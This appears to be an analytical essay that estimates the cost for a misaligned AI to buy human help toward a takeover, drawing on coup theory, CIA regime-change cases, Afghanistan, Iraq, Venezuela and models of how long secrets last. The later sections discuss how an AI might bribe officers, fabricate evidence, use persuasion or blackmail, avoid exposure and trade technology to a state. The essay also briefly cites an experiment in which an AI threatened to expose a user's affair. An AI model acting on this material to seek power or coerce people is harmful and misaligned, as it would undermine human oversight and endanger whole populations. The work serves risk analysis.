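Suppose officers A and B command the only two regiments in the capital, and a coup succeeds only if both join. The table uses invented sums to show what A stands to gain or lose.

| | B joins | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A gains $100,000 | A loses $500,000 |
| A stays loyal | nothing changes for A | nothing changes for A |

B faces the same choice. If each expects the other to join, both join, and if each expects the other to stay loyal, both stay loyal. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will join, and let *b* be a bribe that A receives for joining, whether or not the coup succeeds. A joins if

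p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $500,000 + b > 0.

Without a bribe, officer A will join the coup only if he is more than 83 percent sure that officer B will join too. A $50,000 bribe lowers that threshold to 75 percent. It would win over an officer who puts the chance at 80 percent, but it would be wasted on one who puts it at 90 percent and would have joined anyway. An officer who puts it at 20 percent would want $380,000, or $1.9 million if he had to wait for the money until the coup succeeded.

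The model assigns a monetary value to prison or a firing squad, so everyone in it can be bought for some sum. A real officer may refuse any amount, and he could also take cash in advance and stay loyal.

A secret bribe to A also doesn't change B's expectations, because B doesn't know about it. Good Authority notes that Singh's argument draws heavily on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. If B learned that A had taken a bribe, B might join too, but the government might find out first.

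Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers had apparently begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ended the revolt by ordering his generals to put it down. The Shah's written orders had some of the same power in Iran. A payer without such authority would need some substitute for it. Orbach also complains that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so the officers' indifference to politics may not be universal.

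### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. It defines an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which is a low threshold for anyone who wants lasting control.

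The one-in-two success rate probably overstates a buyer's chances, because a plot enters this count only once somebody openly moves to take power. If the first officer approached reported the offer, the plot would not appear. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* does record known conspiracies. Between 1945 and early 2026 it lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Successes make up 54 percent of attempts, but only 41 percent once conspiracies are included. The true share is presumably lower still, because many conspiracies never come to light.

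Powell and Thyne also leave out attempts in which foreign governments or mercenaries were the main actors. They include the 1953 Iranian coup because Iranians carried it out, with CIA support. The success rate they report is therefore a poor guide to the chances of an outsider who has money but no faction inside the state.

Many rulers try to prevent coups by keeping presidential guards, militias or armed police outside the army's chain of command. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied these forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She found that they made coup attempts more likely to fail but did not make them less common. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force of this kind.

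The two-officer example can be extended to show how rival forces could raise the price of a bribe. If A thinks B is 80 percent likely to join, a bribe of just over $20,000 is enough. If three other forces must join instead of one, each independently with the same 80 percent chance, the chance that all three do is about 51 percent, and A's price rises to about $193,000.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

The following cases differ a great deal in how secure the existing government looked when the money, or the offer of it, arrived.

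| Case | Money | Who had the advantage at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | about $70 million in CIA cash ($133 million today) | the Taliban at first, the American side once the bombing took effect | the Taliban fell |
| Iraq, 2003 | unknown | the United States | the army dissolved |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | mostly unknown | the Taliban, once the United States had agreed to leave | the government fell |
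| Venezuela, 2019 | no established payment | Maduro | the uprising failed |
| Maduro's pilot, 2024–25 | a promise of riches and a $50 million reward | Maduro | the pilot refused |
| Maduro's capture, 2026 | no established payment | the United States | American troops seized Maduro |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | a few million dollars | the government | police arrested the plotters |
| Venezuela, 2020 | $50,000 of a $213 million contract, plus small donations | Maduro | the landing failed |

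The CIA's first team reached northern Afghanistan in late September 2001 with $3 million in cash, according to the memoir of its leader, Gary Schroen. Within days, before American bombing began on 7 October, it had given about half of this to leaders of the Northern Alliance. They had been fighting the Taliban for years and already shared the CIA's aim, so they did not need to change sides.

Taliban commanders were harder to persuade. Bob Woodward's *Bush at War* (2002), the source of the $70 million figure, describes a commander whom the Americans offered $50,000 to defect. He asked for time to think. American special forces then directed a bomb to land just outside his headquarters, and the next day the Americans offered $40,000, which he accepted. Woodward's sources had reason to favor this story, but if it is true, the bombing lowered the price of his defection by a fifth.

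Payment worked less reliably when the Americans wanted something their allies cared less about. In December 2001 the United States paid Afghan militias to help trap Osama bin Laden at Tora Bora. According to a 2009 Senate Foreign Relations Committee report, one militia commander opened surrender talks with al-Qaeda despite American objections. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan.

The evidence from Iraq is thinner. In May 2003 Defense News reported that the United States had paid senior Iraqi officers not to fight. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, said he had letters in which Iraqi generals told him they now worked for him. The names and sums remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot check which units the payments affected. The payments reportedly preceded the invasion, but by then Iraqi officers could see the force gathering in Kuwait and many remembered their defeat in 1991, so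 some might have stood aside without being paid.

Most Iraqi soldiers went home without having to be paid individually, often under bombardment. American planners had hoped that commanders would surrender whole units intact, but that mostly did not happen, according to Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's *Cobra II* (2006). The bribes were poor value if they were meant to deliver working units, though they may have kept some generals from fighting.

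By 2021 the Taliban were making the offers. Susannah George reported in The Washington Post that August that their deals with local officials began in rural districts early in 2020, after the United States agreed to withdraw. The Taliban sometimes paid for weapons. An Afghan officer told her that some people just wanted the money, while others concluded from the American agreement that the Taliban would return to power and wanted to be on the winning side. Many police officers had gone months without wages, which must have made even small payments attractive.

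The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and Kabul nine days later. Each surrender gave the next commander another reason to expect defeat, so later commanders probably needed little or no money to surrender. The US government's special inspector general for Afghanistan concluded that the US decision to withdraw was the most important cause of the collapse. The Taliban almost certainly spent less on the Afghan forces than the United States, which had spent almost $90 billion.

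### Venezuela before the raid

In Venezuela the offers came while President Nicolás Maduro still looked secure. Dissident officers met American officials at least three times from the autumn of 2017, according to WOLA (2018), but the United States gave them no help and the officers did not carry out their planned coup.

In 2019 more than 50 countries recognised Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as president. On 30 April he called on the army to rise against Nicolás Maduro. American officials said afterwards that the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, and other senior figures had agreed to change sides. They stayed with Maduro, and the rebellion "came to nothing", as BBC's *'Bay of Piglets'* puts it. The head of the intelligence service did defect, and a week later Washington lifted its sanctions on him. Public accounts of the talks are mostly about amnesty, sanctions and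 who would keep which job, and do not establish that anyone paid the officers. Perhaps each man was waiting for the others to move first, or Padrino may never have meant to change sides.

Washington also offered a reward for Maduro's arrest. PBS reports that it rose from $15 million in 2020 to $25 million and then, in August 2025, to $50 million. The $50 million reward is about four times the CIA's Iranian budget in today's money.

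The best-documented approach was to Maduro's regular pilot, Bitner Villegas. *‘Are you crazy?’ ‘A little…’ Inside one obsessed U.S. Agent’s $50 million* (Goodman, 2025) reconstructs it from interviews with officials and the pilot's text messages with an American agent, Edwin Lopez. In 2024 Lopez met Villegas at an airport in the Dominican Republic and told him he would become very rich if he secretly flew Maduro to a place where the Americans could arrest Maduro. Villegas did not commit, but he left his phone number. They exchanged messages about a dozen times over the next 16 months, and Lopez once sent him a link to the $50 million reward. In September 2025 Villegas told Lopez that Venezuelans were not traitors, and blocked him.

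Suppose Villegas expected to get the whole $50 million and thought the plan had a 10 percent chance of working. He would do better to refuse if he valued what he would lose by failing at more than about $5.6 million. Maduro had jailed even powerful allies he suspected of disloyalty, and Villegas had three children, so he could easily have valued the loss at more than that. He may also have been sincerely loyal. We can't tell from his messages, because he would have written the same thing if he thought someone was reading his phone.

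Villegas got into trouble even though he refused. The next day an American ally of the opposition published a photograph from the airport meeting, with Lopez cropped out, to make Maduro doubt his pilot. Days later Villegas stood silently on a television programme while its host, the interior minister Diosdado Cabello, laughed at the idea that anybody could buy the armed forces. Other officers had now seen that talking to a buyer could put them in danger even if they turned him down.

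### The capture of Maduro

American special forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. He had offered the United States access to Venezuelan oil to prevent an attack, but Trump said he had vetoed the deal, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026).

The New York Times reported that someone inside the Venezuelan government had told the CIA where Maduro was. The informant's existence is fairly well supported, but accounts of the report disagree about payment, which is less well supported. C5N's *Cómo fue la infiltración de un agente de la CIA* claims that the informant received the $50 million reward Washington had offered. L'Orient Today says only that the reward had been offered, and that it is unclear how the CIA recruited the informant. At a press conference after Maduro's capture, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said "I guess we saved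 $50 million", and Trump joked that nobody should be allowed to claim the reward, according to Raw Story's *Trump says he partially deserves $50M reward for capture of Venezuelan president* (2026). These remarks suggest that the reward was still unpaid, though the CIA could have paid the informant from its own funds.

Even if the CIA did pay the informant, it was paying for information, as the KGB did with Ames, rather than for soldiers to defect or stand aside. A CBS News report carried by The Star (2026) describes the informant as one part of an extensive network that included intercepted signals and overhead surveillance. The CIA's deputy director gave hacking much of the credit for Maduro's capture, though this was at a cybersecurity conference (Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*).

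A payment to the army would be more relevant here. Firstpost reports that some observers suspect a secret deal, because low-flying American helicopters met so little fire. Nobody has documented one, and there are other explanations. The raid came during airstrikes and a blackout. *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (Barraez, 2026) cites an intelligence report that Maduro ignored a warning from Padrino on 28 December, along with his proposal to cancel Christmas leave and raise readiness. Cuba's government said 32 of its military and intelligence personnel died in the raid, so some of the people around Maduro probably did fight.

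Politicians may have made promises without being paid for them. Washington had been in contact with Cabello for months, according to Fakti's summary of a Reuters report. The Guardian reported that the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, had secretly promised to cooperate with the Americans. Her government called the story "fake", according to the Miami Herald, and she said in July that she had not known about the operation (Aponte, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez habló de la captura de Maduro*).

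The government began to cooperate openly after the raid. Rodríguez, now acting president, first condemned the raid as "barbaric", but on 15 January she met the CIA's director in Caracas to discuss cooperation. One night of force had made the government cooperative within two weeks, after nearly six years of rewards had failed to split it. The United States had removed Maduro but left most of his government in place. CBS News' *Most of Nicolás Maduro's top aides remain in Venezuela* reports that his closest aides stayed in the country.

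### Two private plots

Private buyers have tried to overthrow governments with much less backing. In March 2004 Zimbabwean police arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer, and about 70 men whose plane had stopped in Harare to collect weapons. They were on their way to Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich African country, to replace its president with an exiled politician. Adam Roberts tells the story in *The Wonga Coup* (2006). Private investors supplied the money, usually estimated at a few million dollars. The plan had leaked weeks earlier, and South African officials warned both Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea. The men on the plane were arrested before they could find out whether any local soldiers would join them.

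The 2020 plot against Maduro had almost no cash. In 2019, representatives of Guaidó agreed to pay about $213 million to Silvercorp USA, a security company run by a former American soldier, but they paid only $50,000 before the relationship broke down. The company went ahead with Venezuelan exiles training in Colombia, who could sometimes afford only two meals a day. One exiled legislator told the BBC that he had sold his car and apartment to help.

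According to Bellingcat's *The Venezuela/Silvercorp USA Saga Keeps Getting Weirder* (2020), the plotters aimed to start a nationwide rebellion and capture Maduro. About 60 men set out by boat in early May, two days after the Associated Press published details of the plot. Venezuelan forces killed eight of them and captured most of the rest. No army unit rebelled. A Venezuelan colonel had little reason to think that 60 badly supplied men would win, and good reason to expect his colleagues to agree.

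In both plots the money came before the balance of force had shifted, and it did not cause a shift. The full $213 million would have paid for more men and better weapons, but it would also have meant more people who could reveal the plot.

A misaligned AI with that budget and no army would have much the same problem. It might do better by persuading officers that their colleagues had already switched than by paying them, since software can fabricate evidence cheaply. But this can also fail, as it did in Turkey in 2016. Orbach recounts that the plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had won. President Erdoğan then addressed the country through an iPhone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks.

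## How much an AI would have to spend

The history of covert regime change offers a quick answer. The CIA's budget for Iran in 1953 is worth $12.7 million today, and 39 percent of the covert American attempts to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989 succeeded. Dividing the budget by the success rate gives a naive price for one government:

$12.7 million ÷ 0.39 ≈ $33 million

At that price, if each of Karnofsky's 300 million AI workers earned $1,000, together they could pay for about 9,000 changes of government in a year. The world has only about 200 countries, so the estimate probably leaves something out.

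### Why $33 million is the wrong price

The $12.7 million is the budget of one unusually cheap success, while the 39 percent is the success rate across 64 operations, some of which armed rebels for years. A consistent calculation would divide the average cost of all 64 by that rate, but many of the budgets are not public.

Dividing by a success rate also assumes that the payer can keep trying, with the same 39 percent chance each time. Three attempts would then give a 77 percent chance of at least one success, and five would give 92 percent. But attempts against the same government tend to fail for the same reasons. When the CIA tried to overthrow Albania's communist government from 1949, some of the exiles it backed had collaborated with the wartime fascist occupation, so they had little hope of popular support, however many landings the CIA paid for. Its radio broadcasts began at 4 p.m.,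 two hours before the government turned on the electricity. Soviet intelligence also found out where the exiles would land, but Denison (2020), in *Stay Out of the Regime Change Business*, argues that they would have failed anyway.

At the extreme, suppose that 39 percent of governments would fall to any attempt and the rest would survive every attempt. The historical record would look the same, but someone who needed to bring down one particular government would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding, no matter how many times they tried.

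A failed attempt at regime change can also make the next one harder. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses O'Rourke's finding that governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to get into military disputes with the United States afterwards. The United States could withstand those disputes, but an AI might not get a second attempt if its developers discovered the first.

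The price also depends on who is paying. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) concludes that the Iranian coup would have been impossible without the CIA and British intelligence, although various Iranian factions took part. General Zahedi spent the coup hiding in a CIA safe house, according to MERIP. An AI could pay someone to rent a safe house, but it could not offer American backing.

The targets were often weak or friendly. According to Rovner and colleagues' discussion, Washington did best against weak states that were both democracies and American allies. Iran is less clear-cut. Mossadeq had lost his oil revenue, but MERIP quotes American officials who believed that he had a "powerful popular following" and that his supporters led the army.

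Finally, the budget left out most of the money. Soon after the coup, the United States gave Zahedi's government $45 million in emergency aid, according to Time. *Ike Promises “Sympathetic Consideration” To Iran* adds $23.5 million in technical assistance, some of which Iran might have received anyway. The emergency aid alone is worth about $570 million today. Because the United States had to pay it only if the coup succeeded, it should not be divided by the success rate:

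$33 million + $570 million ≈ $600 million

This is about 18 times the naive price. Someone who only wanted Mossadeq gone could have skipped the aid, but the new government might not have lasted long without it. According to Time's *Iran Rescue Operation*, Iran's survival "depended directly on a U.S. handout".

Even $600 million is a price for replacing a government, which gives the buyer much less than control of the new one. O'Rourke found that governments installed by the United States were no more likely than others to vote with it at the United Nations, adopt similar foreign policies or trade with it more. In 1963 the CIA supported a coup that overthrew South Vietnam's president, but rival officers then threatened one coup after another. Denison argues that this instability drew the United States deeper into the Vietnam War, which cost far more than the CIA paid the plotters.

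### A range for each kind of help

A separate estimate for each kind of help is more useful than one total. The ranges below are in today's dollars and come from the cases in the earlier sections, mostly from people who accepted an offer. The true price could easily fall outside these ranges.

| What the money buys | Rough range | Main evidence | What the range leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single act by a stranger | $10 to $30,000 | Jobs offered on Telegram | Failed jobs |
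| Secrets from any willing insider | $5,000 to $10 million | American spies | The search for a seller |
| Help from one particular insider | No price | | |
| A legislator's favour | $5,000 to $1 million | Gill, Abscam, Menendez | Middlemen and refusals |
| A majority in a legislature | Just under $600,000 a month in Peru; no price elsewhere | Montesinos | His power over the courts |
| An election campaign | $1 million to $450 million | Races in the United States, Chile and Moldova | Any assurance of winning |
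| An attempt to overthrow a government | $10 million to $100 million | CIA budgets | Military power, diplomacy and later aid |
| An army's agreement to stand aside | No price | | |
| Lasting control of a state | No price | | |

Something listed as "No price" may still be possible to buy. Some Iraqi generals apparently took money not to fight, for instance, but the sums are secret and an invasion was coming anyway.

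Montesinos came closest to buying lasting control of a state. His bribes to legislators, judges and television owners totaled about $7 million a month in today's money, or some $85 million a year. An outsider could not get the same control just by spending that much, because Montesinos also had the powers of the state, and even he eventually lost control.

Lasting control may also be expensive because the more a payer demands of a ruler, the more it may have to spend to keep him in office. Denison notes that rulers installed by a foreign power must choose between serving its wishes and winning support at home, and that those who obey too often get overthrown.

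The rows can't be added up to give the price of a takeover, because a takeover might need only a few of the items or something that isn't in the table. No one seems to have published an estimate to compare the figures with. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* considers the resources AIs might have rather than what human help would cost.

### The chance of staying hidden

None of these ranges includes exposure risk. Suppose each person approached has an independent chance *r* of reporting it. The chance that *n* approaches all stay hidden is then

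(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Approaches | *r* = 1% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | less than 0.01% |

To have a 90 percent chance of keeping 50 approaches hidden, a payer would need to approach people of whom only about one in 475 would report the offer. This calculation leaves out the size of the payment. A larger offer might tempt someone who would have reported a smaller one, but it might also make that person more suspicious.

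Nobody has a good estimate of *r*, the chance that a person who is approached reports it. In Abscam, one of the nine members of Congress approached reportedly told the authorities. At that rate, 50 approaches would have about a 0.3 percent chance of staying hidden, but most of the nine were hand-picked.

Uncertainty about *r* somewhat improves a payer's odds. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in a group would ever report an approach and an even chance that each member would do so 4 percent of the time. The average is 2 percent, and if *r* were known to be 2 percent, the chance of keeping 50 approaches hidden would be about 36 percent. Here it is about 56 percent, because half the time there is no risk at all. People who all have crimes to hide may be such a group, but colleagues who compare notes would make the odds worse.

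The consequences of being reported matter as much to the payer as the likelihood of it. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes O'Rourke's finding that "most operations failed to remain covert", yet the United States kept mounting them for four decades. Like Iran in Israel, it could accept exposure and keep operating, but an AI could not do so if investigators could trace it and shut it down.

### How long people keep a secret

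An approach may take only a few minutes, but the people who accept have to keep the secret for as long as it matters. The best-known attempt to calculate how long they can do so is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that faking the moon landings, for example, would have taken too many people to stay secret. If *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident, he puts the chance of exposure within *t* years at

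*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

For small groups this is close to 1 − e^(−*Npt*), so doubling the number of people raises the risk about as much as doubling the number of years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that were eventually exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Secret | People who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
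|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. For ten years the limit is 1,257 people, and for a century it is 125. At the highest rate, the same formula gives limits of about 42 people for five years and 21 for ten.

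Even at Grimes's highest rate, a bribery scheme with fifty recipients would have only about a 1.2 percent chance of being exposed in a year. At 0.5 percent per person per month, the invented rate in the sceptics' case, the chance would be about 95 percent. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, and Grimes's figures for it are weak.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions rather than the people who knew the secret. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 knew, each person's chance of exposing it, *p*, was about a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to get the lowest possible *p*. That was a cautious choice for testing conspiracy theories, but it understates the risk that bribery will be exposed.

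Hagen also objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can list the ones that never did. If most secrets last, the average *p* could instead be lower than Grimes estimated. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than offset it.

Hagen also disputes that a single leak is enough. An AT&T technician described NSA surveillance in 2006, and two NSA employees also tried to raise the alarm, but none had the impact of Edward Snowden, who produced proof in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. Hanssen kept spying for years after his brother-in-law voiced suspicions. A plan also needs to stay secret only until it has worked, and a seizure of power might take days.

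Hagen also discusses the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's point that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Snowden and Buxtun discovered it through their work. A payer who counts only the people he has paid will therefore underestimate the risk of exposure, because their colleagues may also find out.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Where the number of people in on a secret shrank over time, its graphs showed the chance that the secret had already come out going down, which is impossible. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed this out within days. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for changing numbers with

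*L* = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*s*) d*s*),

where φ(*s*) is the rate of exposure at time *s* and the integral runs from 0 to *t*. The version for a constant number of people was correct, so his main results stood. Other commenters objected that he had only three examples, one of which gave a *p* some 60 times higher than the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

For bribery, they are only slightly better than none. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which was often how the payments in earlier sections were exposed. For example, police searched Gill's phone, and the FBI found Kuo's name in another spy's address book. The model also leaves out people who refuse an offer and report it, since they never join the conspiracy.

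### How an AI differs from earlier payers

All these figures come from human payers, and an AI would differ from them in ways that could make help either cheaper or dearer.

An AI could make many more offers at once than a human buyer could. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that copies of an AI might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people. In the earlier example, each small state had a 2 percent chance of accepting the buyer's offer and a 5 percent chance of reporting it, so asking them one after another worked at most 29 percent of the time. If 100 people with the same odds receive an offer at the same moment, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one accepts, but a more than 99 percent chance that at least one reports it. Simultaneous offers would therefore help a payer who needs a single act that is over before anyone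 investigates, but would be disastrous for one who needs the recipient's loyalty for a year.

Hiding the purpose of a job would reduce *N* in Grimes's formula, because people who don't know the purpose can't reveal it. But this works best for jobs that look lawful, which are already cheap.

Krook points out that an AI agent could combine payment with persuasion. He also mentions an experiment in which an AI threatened to reveal a user's affair. Persuasion might lower the price, especially for someone wavering, but the experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions and small donations, not willingness to risk prison.

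That risk is where an AI would be at its greatest disadvantage. Leaving out conscience, a recipient will want at least

*q* × *S*,

where *q* is his chance of going to prison and *S* is the sum for which he would accept the sentence. Suppose a legislator puts *S* at $5 million. If the payer influences the courts and can keep *q* down to 2 percent, the minimum bribe is $100,000. If the payer cannot protect him and *q* is 20 percent, it is $1 million. Montesinos could offer that kind of protection, so his prices may be too low for an AI by a factor of ten or more, even for an identical favour.

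An AI would also have no public offices to give away. A government can reward an ally with a ministry or an ambassadorship at little cost. An AI could promise jobs in a future government, but only people who expected it to win would value them, so it would have to pay everyone else in cash.

An AI would also lack a trusted name. This hardly matters for small jobs on Telegram, but an officer deciding whether to join a coup would presumably want to know who was behind it. An AI might pose as someone more credible, as the CIA did in Guatemala, though the FBI found it hard to keep up the pretence of its fictional sheikhs for long.

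Valuable technology could offset some of these disadvantages. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would embody intellectual property worth a small to moderate share of the world economy. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum six months earlier to train an AI that could merely transform the world. Even 1 percent of a world economy of about $100 trillion is $1 trillion, some 1,700 times the $600 million estimate for Iran.

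But that is what the technology would be worth to someone who could use it freely, and an AI in hiding would probably get much less. If Christiano is right, its customers could already buy something nearly as good from a legitimate company. They would also have to trust technology from a seller whose goals they did not know.

A government that accepted such a trade could give the AI things it otherwise lacked, such as legal protection, jobs for its allies and an official name for its payments. The prices in the table would then be a poor guide to what the AI would have to spend, because it would have a state's backing, as the CIA did. But the government would know it was dealing with an AI and could report it, demand more or try to take control of it.
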